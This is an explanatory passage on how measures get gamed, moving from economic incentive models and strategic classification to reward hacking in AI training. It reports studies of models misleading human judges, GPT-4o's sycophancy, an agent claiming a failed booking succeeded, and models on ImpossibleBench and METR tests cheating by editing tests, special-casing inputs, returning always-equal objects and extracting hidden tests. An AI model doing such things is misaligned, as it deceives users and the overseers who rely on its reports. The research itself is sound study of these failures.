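Let *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, with *C*₁₂ = 0.5, the employer should pay half of what the measured work is worth. If doing one task makes the other easier, with *C*₁₂ = −0.5, the employer should pay one and a half times its worth, because the reward also encourages the unmeasured work. If the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is worth three times as much, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should charge the worker for doing the measured work, even though it is useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom's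 full formula lowers the rate further when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

Sometimes it is better to pay a fixed fee than to reward performance. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but has trouble measuring courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder enjoys work up to a point, and so will work some hours for a fixed fee and divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on careful work costs the builder some of the bonus, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. When a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus.

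The builder's case is extreme, because few jobs lose all their value when one quality is missing. It also depends on people doing useful work without a bonus. Where they do, an employer can separate the tasks, giving strong incentives to the person whose work is easy to measure and a salary to the person whose work is not. A clinic might pay a billing clerk by results and its doctors a salary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. These are comparisons between firms, though, and firms that choose different contracts may differ in other ways.

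A measure can also cover the right activity but give credit for it at the wrong times. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe George Baker's model of this problem, in which the worker knows which situations call for effort but the employer sees only an imperfect measure of the results.

Suppose that hard and easy visits are equally common, and that a unit of effort is worth $3 on a hard visit and $1 on an easy one. The measure credits each unit at $1 on a hard visit and $3 on an easy one, perhaps because easy visits leave more time for writing. *e* units of effort cost the doctor *e*²/2 dollars. If the insurer pays the full credited amount, the doctor works hardest on the easy visits, and the average gain after the cost of effort is $0.50 a visit. Paying 60 cents per credited dollar raises the gain to $0.90 because it reduces wasted effort. If the measure were accurate, paying the full amount would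 produce a gain of $2.50.

### A distortion index for AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI systems. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, to divide among several qualities of its output. The designer gives each quality a true weight *w*, and the evaluation system gives each measured quality a reward weight *r*. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising output under these effective weights:

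measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*

The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to whatever the agent has absorbed of the designer's goal. What the agent has absorbed plays the same role as the builder's willingness to do careful work for a fixed fee. The distortion index *D* of a quality is its effective weight divided by its true weight.

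In a simple example, a note's completeness and accuracy are equally valuable, but the evaluation measures only completeness. Both have a true weight of 1, while their evaluation weights are 1 for completeness and 0 for accuracy. With λ at 0.8, the effective weight is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for completeness and 0.2 for accuracy. If output equals the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these effective weights, 1 and 0.04, so completeness gets 1/1.04 of the effort, or about 96 per cent.

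| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Measured output | Unmeasured output | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.8, a designer who looked only at the evaluation would see output rise from 0.71 to 0.98, even though total value fell by 17 per cent. At λ = 0.5, the loss is about 5 per cent, because a small shift away from an even split of effort reduces total value very little.

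The index is attractive because a developer could calculate it before releasing a model. Developers can often find a reward model's weights by differentiation, which shows how much the reward changes when one quality changes slightly. They can ask users or experts for the true weights. The value of λ is harder to find because developers must compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave testing their predictions to future work.

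They wrongly state that an agent puts too much effort into a measured quality only if its index is above 1, and too little if it is below 1. In the worked case, completeness has an index of 1, but its share of effort still rises from 50 to 96 per cent. If the evaluation weight is 0.5, the index falls to 0.6 and the share is still 90 per cent. Because the budget is fixed, effort depends on how each index compares with the others. A developer can still use the indices to rank qualities that are equally valuable and equally easy to produce.

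Wang and Huang's larger claim is that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. They start from the premise that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures. But a single score can depend on every quality. In the worked case, a score equal to completeness plus accuracy has one dimension instead of two, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort equally between them. The proof excludes this score by assuming, in its effective weights, that some qualities receive no reward. The distortion therefore comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly, and having fewer dimensions does not guarantee either.

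Wang and Huang reply to a version of this objection by pointing out that an agent with a single score can improve in only one direction. That does no harm if the direction is right. In practice, a score is very unlikely to match the goal exactly, and Skalse and colleagues' result that unhackable proxies are rare supports that more modest claim. Wang and Huang also accept that the distortion shrinks when the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities.

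Because the budget is fixed, evaluation also can't make the agent work harder. As the evaluation weight in the worked case shrinks towards zero, the agent returns to the even split, so the model makes a partial evaluation look worse than none. An employer who pays for measured work usually hopes to get more work in total, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes that benefit.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. A developer who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but 10 per cent with 100.

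The arithmetic is correct, but Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking then grows without limit does not follow from it. When the worked case is extended to many equally valuable qualities, the loss is 17 per cent if the evaluation covers half of them and peaks at about 25 per cent if it covers a sixth. The loss falls to 7 per cent if the evaluation covers one in a hundred, because the few measured qualities can draw only a limited amount of effort away from the rest.

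### When people know how the classifier works

The insurer has so far not reacted to the doctor's behaviour, but in strategic classification the designer anticipates such behaviour. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which wants correct labels, and a Contestant, who wants favourable ones. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant then changes each input if a better label is worth more than the cost of the change. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds.

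Suppose a visit is complex if an honest note would score at least 0.60. The complex label is still worth $40, there are no audits, and padding costs the clinic $2 for each 0.01 added to the score. A clinic will then add up to 0.20, at a cost of up to $40, to reach the threshold. If the insurer publishes a threshold of 0.60, every visit with an honest score of 0.40 or more is labeled complex. If it publishes 0.80 instead, only visits with an honest score of at least 0.60 are labeled complex, so every label is correct.

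But the doctors who treated difficult patients now have to pad their notes to collect money they had already earned. For a doctor with an honest score of 0.60, the padding costs the whole $40. *Strategic Classification* counts only the Jury's accuracy, so this cost does not affect the Jury's choice. Milli and colleagues include it in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) and show that making a classifier more robust to gaming also widens the gap between the costs that advantaged and disadvantaged groups bear.

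For example, a small practice without drafting software might pay $4 for each 0.01, so it can add only 0.10. At the 0.80 threshold, it loses the payment for complex visits with honest scores between 0.60 and 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would restore those payments, but the large clinic could then pass ordinary visits with honest scores of 0.50 or higher, so no single threshold labels both clinics' visits correctly.

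The insurer also needs to know what padding costs, and real notes have many features that doctors can alter. The Jury's problem is manageable if the cost of changing an input depends only on comparing two numbers, one for the old input and one for the new, because the best classifier is then a threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that assumption "strong and somewhat unrealistic". For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding even a locally optimal classifier. These are worst-case results, so an insurer with a simple billing rule may still find a good threshold.

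A designer who doesn't know the costs can learn from how people respond. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer publishes a classifier, observes the response, and revises it for the next round. This is closer to an insurer's position, though doctors would have to put up with rules that keep changing. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the literature as "far from being applicable in real social settings".

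### Gaming and real improvement

People can also raise a score by changing what it measures. A pupil who studies and a pupil who obtains the answers both do better on the test. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), ask when an evaluator can design a rule that rewards studying. They find that no rule works if people can score better on the features the evaluator sees by moving effort from the desired activity to an undesired one.

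Suppose an hour reviewing a patient's medicines adds two items to the notes, and an hour pasting in old records adds five. Changing the price per item will not help the insurer, because pasting always earns more per hour. The insurer needs to add a feature that reviewing improves and pasting does not, such as the number of medicines that a pharmacist confirms the doctor has changed, and give it enough weight to make reviewing pay more per hour. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand the classifier. This would cover doctors who know that longer notes pay more but have never seen the formula.

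To choose such a feature, the insurer has to know which features cause better care. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. For example, past claims might show that patients with detailed medication lists do better. This could be because the lists prevent mistakes, or because careful doctors write longer lists. Paying for detailed lists would improve care only in the first case, but a classifier could predict outcomes equally well in both.

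When an insurer pays more for complex visits, a doctor can earn more by ordering an unnecessary examination. The examination makes the visit more complex, so the label is correct and an audit of the notes finds no error. In the causal sense, the doctor has changed the outcome instead of gaming the score. But the insurer wanted to pay for difficult cases without increasing their number.

### A formula that allows for manipulation

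Hennessy and Goodhart study predicted amounts instead of yes-or-no labels, and they calculate how far manipulation pushes the predictions off. Suppose that an insurer's records from an honest period show that each diagnosis on a note goes with $6 of extra work, so its formula pays $6 for each one. Adding *a* unnecessary diagnoses costs a doctor (3/2) × *a*² dollars in time and risk. The doctor gains most by adding two, which bring in $12 and cost $6. In general, if the formula pays β for each unit and the cost is (*c*/2) × *a*², then

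manipulation = β/*c*

overpayment = β²/*c*

The overpayment grows with the square of the price per diagnosis, so doubling the price quadruples the overpayment. Hennessy and Goodhart show that cross-validation, the usual way of testing a formula on records held back from the original data, fails to detect this bias because nobody had a reason to manipulate those records.

If every doctor faces the same known cost of padding, the insurer can easily correct for it by subtracting $12 from every payment while still paying $6 per diagnosis. Its predictions are then as accurate as they were in the honest period, but each doctor still spends $6 on padding. The $12 is deducted whether or not a doctor pads, so a doctor who stopped would save $6 and lose $12 in payments.

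The insurer needs a different correction if the cost depends on how much a doctor exaggerates relative to the truth. A doctor with ten real diagnoses can then add more than a doctor with two, so the insurer has to lower the price per diagnosis. Suppose adding *a* diagnoses to *x* real ones costs the doctor 4*a*²/*x* dollars. At $6 per diagnosis, a doctor with ten real diagnoses would report 17.5 and collect $105 instead of the correct $60. At $4, the doctor would report 15 and collect $60.

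Ridge regression, a common statistical method, limits the sum of the squared coefficients in a formula. Analysts use it to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, but it also limits overpayment when the cost of manipulating an input does not depend on the input's true value. Hennessy and Goodhart find that analysts who care only about accuracy will apply it too lightly because they ignore the time people spend on manipulation. Averaging several different models also reduces this wasted time.

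The corrections depend on knowing what manipulation costs. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which the bias cannot be removed completely because of how people differ, as with the large clinic and the small practice. They also cite Björkegren and colleagues, who tried a manipulation-proof formula in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Buying the evaluator

All these remedies rely on someone who reports honestly. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model in which the person who checks the work can be bribed. A principal hires a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent, which the supervisor can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of that money to stay silent. To prevent the deal, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for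 reporting the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it.

With a 1 per cent chance of an audit and a fine of $8,000, *K* was $80 and the owner's best threshold was 0.5. If an auditor who finds a wrong label will accept a $4,000 bribe to report nothing, *K* falls to 1 per cent of $4,000, or $40, and the owner does best by labelling every visit complex. Raising the fine is only a partial answer, because it also raises the bribe that the owner would be willing to pay.

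The insurer could instead offer the auditor $8,000 for each error proved, which is as much as the owner could gain by hiding it. If keeping a bribe secret wastes half of it, $4,000 would be enough. But the reward also gives the auditor a reason to report errors that don't exist. In Tirole's model, the supervisor cannot do this because forgery is impossible. But whether a visit was complex is partly a matter of judgement, and an auditor can stretch a judgement more easily than forge a document.

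The agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so there is never any proof to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) model this deal in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

A capable AI agent might weaken its evaluator without paying anyone. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its output hard to assess than by improving it. Past that point, a more capable agent could be worse for its designer. They offer only a partial argument for this conjecture.

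No bribe is necessary if the evaluator's owner already profits from the report. Suppose a software vendor scores a clinic's notes and takes 10 per cent of the extra $40, while the clinic pays any fines. With *K* at $80, the clinic keeps $36 and would choose a threshold of 1 − 36/80 = 0.55. The vendor earns $4 for each complex label and risks nothing, so it would choose a threshold of zero. If they set the threshold together and can divide the proceeds freely, they will choose 0.5, because together they gain $40 and risk $80.

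The parties' contract therefore matters most when the vendor controls the threshold and the clinic cannot see it. Even if the insurer then doubled the clinic's fines, the labels would not change. A flat fee would remove the vendor's direct share, but the vendor would still want to keep its customers, who can switch to whichever product bills the most. The clinic also chooses the vendor and sets its pay, whereas in Tirole's model the principal does this for the supervisor. The insurer therefore has no more reason to trust the vendor's score than the clinic's own description of the visit.

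## Experiments in which a score trains a model

Unlike a vendor who earns a share of each bill, a developer usually loses when a score is inflated, because the model is trained on it. Scores still get inflated in training, and researchers can study this more closely than in billing because they can repeat a training run with one thing changed.

### From an answer to a reward

Developers of language models take rewards from three main kinds of scorer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices. If the reward model scores two answers *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A is

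1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A one-point lead in the reward model's score implies a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring of two answers, and a two-point lead implies an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the model until these percentages fit the choices people made. The model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

A developer can replace the reward model with an AI judge, a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. For code and mathematics, an automatic checker is often enough. Unit tests, for example, are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge has its own biases, and that a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as sound reasoning.

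The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model produces *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. One common method samples a group of answers to the same request and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the scorer overrates an answer by 3 points because of its confident tone, for example, that error enters the advantage calculation.

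| Answer | True quality | Scorer's error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.2 |
| D | 5 | +3 | 8 | +1.5 |

Answer D is only average, but training pushes towards it nine times as hard as towards C, the best of the four. Without the error, C would have an advantage of +1.4 and D would have none. The algorithm receives only the rewards, so it reinforces a scoring error just as it reinforces merit. Over thousands of rounds, the model drifts towards whatever style of answer produces the error. This happens only with errors that vary from one answer to another. If the scorer overrated all four answers by 3 points, subtracting the average would cancel the error.

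### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. The experiment would have needed a very large number of human ratings, so they replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold judge, and defined quality by its scores. The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold judge.

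At first the gold score rose with the proxy score. Then it peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

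best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at the start, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
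|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who samples 60,000 answers here ends up with a worse one than if they had sampled 10. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would be twice as high and would come at about 24 million samples, so in practice best-of-*n* would never reach the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers. The formula then predicted the results well in runs with up to 60,000 answers, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the original runs.

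The researchers also varied one part of the set-up at a time. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, a proxy of any size did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits its scorer faster, though two sizes are too few to settle it. A KL penalty, which reduces the model's reward as it moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

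The design makes it easier to tell why the gold score fell. The gold judge both labelled the proxies' training data and graded the final answers, so careless labelling cannot explain the fall. The proxies must have copied the gold judge imperfectly, and optimisation must have favoured answers they scored wrongly. The fall also rules out the mildest theory, in which the discrepancy between proxy and gold scores is independent and normally distributed, because the gold score would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant of Goodhart's law is mainly responsible, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxies learned from, but no run isolated that variant from the others.

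The experiment does not show how closely real raters resemble the gold judge. The gold judge and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share blind spots, which would not show up as a fall in the gold judge's score. The gold judge's scores also define quality, so they cannot be wrong within the experiment. If it scores confident mistakes highly, they count as good answers. Gao and colleagues name the gap between raters' labels and what people want as the main thing their set-up does not capture. They also warn that the curves may fail for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

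### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that gap with real people. They separated three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the reward used in training.

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 people, who had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students, who had 10 minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for judging correctly, and none of them knew whether the work they judged came from the model before or after RLHF.

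| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this kind of task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare results on the same questions.

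Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on how people check code. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the student's own check, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed the student's check. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading.

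The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't simply making less effort. In the most useful control, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness. That model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. So reinforcement learning alone does not produce misleading answers, and the flaw in the reward matters.

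Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults in the reading task. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent did not contain enough to answer the questions. Without that information, a model has little to learn except how to argue for a guess. In their re-run of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time.

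After fixing these faults, they repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model that reasoned in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward rose with it. They conclude that the two faults caused all the reward hacking in that setting.

In one run, Chandna and colleagues put the faults back but kept the other changes, and accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They no longer count this as reward hacking, because the true result did not get worse, but it still counts under the looser definition. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model learned so little, while the newer model or the written reasoning may explain why its accuracy stopped falling.

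Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). That limit could itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct when its reward carries little information about correctness. It is still unclear whether, or how often, this happens in well-run RLHF.

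### When users supply the reward

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters, who have instructions to follow, from users, who say whether they liked an answer. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led deployed products to mislead people. A reward based on users' feedback can favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later post, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, it said that it had added a reward based on users'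 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

A small change in the mixture of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose (with invented numbers) that flattery gains 3 points in user ratings and loses 1 point on the main reward. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has a weight of 1 − *w*, flattery pays when

3*w* > 1 − *w*

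or when *w* is above 25 per cent. Raising the weight of user ratings from 20 to 30 per cent would turn flattery from a loss into a gain, even though the main reward still penalises it as before.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. People who enjoy flattery tend to rate it well in an A/B test too, so the test shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check.

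The evidence that the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is OpenAI's own diagnosis. The company also adjusted the model's default personality in the same update, so the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. An experiment would compare two versions of the update that differed only in whether the reward included the ratings.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

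In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that contained no information about correctness. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They expressed each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3. They instructed the model to end with a line giving its answer, but the reward did not depend on that line.

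| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those that answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model became less useful mainly because it stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows, and by the end of training most responses reached the limit. Because the answer line came last, it may have been cut off. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this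 for later work.

They also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward. But adding an answer line to a given essay leaves the reward almost unchanged, so unless space is short, the model has no reason to leave it out. The proof shows a strict preference for not answering only when it compares long essays without an answer to short responses with one. The length limit is therefore the more likely explanation for the missing answers, although both explanations start from the same faulty reward.

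The rise in accuracy among answered questions is based on only about 35 responses. In a smaller set of 84 questions, that accuracy fell from 54.2 per cent to one correct answer out of five. Neither figure shows whether the model could still reason about law.

Sahoo and Shenk say that their results match Gao and colleagues' qualitatively. But their model's accuracy at three points in the first tenth of training was 50, 44 and 33 per cent, without the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. The difference makes sense, because Gao and colleagues trained their proxies to imitate the gold judge, so following a proxy helped for a while. Nobody had fitted the legal reward to correct answers. The study covers one model and a single training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

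Two of Sahoo and Shenk's measures failed in ways that matter to anyone who monitors training. They designed the first to detect responses that merely look authoritative, but it depended mostly on length. Training pushed length to its maximum, so almost every response received nearly the same score and the measure became useless. The second, a citation check, tested only whether a case name had a plausible form. It passed all 12 names it found in the smaller set, although five of them were the same unverified case, "Boxx v. Long".

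### AI judges that pass failed work

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested AI judges that read the whole record of an agent's work, which a developer might expect to be a less crude reward than counting citations. Agents are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In one test, agents handled customer-service requests for shops and airlines. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so the researchers knew which attempts had succeeded. The judge saw only the record of the conversation and the actions.

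Of the 62 attempts in the test set, 52 had failed. A judge with general grading instructions passed 9 of the failures. Quinn and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, using examples the judge had got wrong, until the judge's verdicts agreed better with the real outcomes. With the new instructions, the judge passed 6 of the failures. In one of the three cases it newly caught, the booking system had returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

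The number of over-credited failures fell from 9 to 6, a drop of a third rather than the roughly half that Quinn and colleagues describe, and a difference of three attempts could easily be chance (*p* = 0.248). On a second test, with online shopping, the two judges did almost equally well, passing 23 and 22 of 47 failures. Adding four worked examples to the general instructions made the judge worse in the customer-service test, where it passed 17 failures.

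Both judges also rejected 8 of the 10 successful attempts. If a developer had used the general judge's verdicts as a training reward, 9 of the 11 rewarded attempts would have been failures. With the improved instructions, the share would still have been three-quarters. Quinn and colleagues did not train anything on these verdicts, so the experiment does not show what an agent would have learned from them. They also used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might do much better.

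### Tests that contradict the task

Unit tests, unlike the judge, can't be swayed by a confident report, but a program can pass a test for the wrong reason, and this is often hard to prove. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, the description might require a function to return 2 for a certain input, while the test passes only if it returns 3. They instructed models to follow the description, stop if a test was wrong, and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had broken the instructions.

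The results depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks that involved fixing faults in real software projects and had a wrong value in one test. It passed 54 per cent when each altered test appeared beside the original it contradicted. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Some wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Some returned an object that compared as equal to anything. The Claude models in the study mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods.

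Zhong and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time, which reveals some of the causes of cheating. On the puzzles with contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. The loosest instructions told models to pass all the tests, which might excuse a model for putting the tests first. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the next version dropped that demand.

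In the software projects, letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average rate across all models from 33 to 38 per cent. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

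These comparisons show what makes a trained model cheat more or less in a given situation, but not which training reward taught it to cheat, because Zhong and colleagues tested models that other companies had already trained. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, so the developer's choices probably matter too. The figures also come from tasks with no honest solution, so GPT-5's cheating rate of 76 per cent does not apply to ordinary programming work, which can usually be solved honestly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

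Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns shortcuts in training may also misbehave in other ways. They cite evidence that such models can conceal their intentions or only pretend to comply, and that this behaviour can survive later safety training. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task and applies this lesson to other tasks. Testing that explanation requires at least two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training reward could be exploited, and tests of behaviour that the reward did not cover. ImpossibleBench has no such pair, so a high cheating rate there does not show whether the model would deceive people elsewhere.

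### How a scoring rule moves a measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

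METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in each row. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard rule. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so the 270-hour estimate depends on extending a curve well past the data.

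Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed all of them without cheating, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

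## Experiments in which a label or count decides a payment

Sol earned no money by cheating on METR's tests, but when a label or count decides a bill, somebody may profit from changing it. A researcher can test whether anyone can change the measure (opportunity), whether they would gain from changing it (motive), and whether they do change it once money is at stake (response). Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and most experiments on paid measures cover only one or two.

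### Images that change a diagnosis

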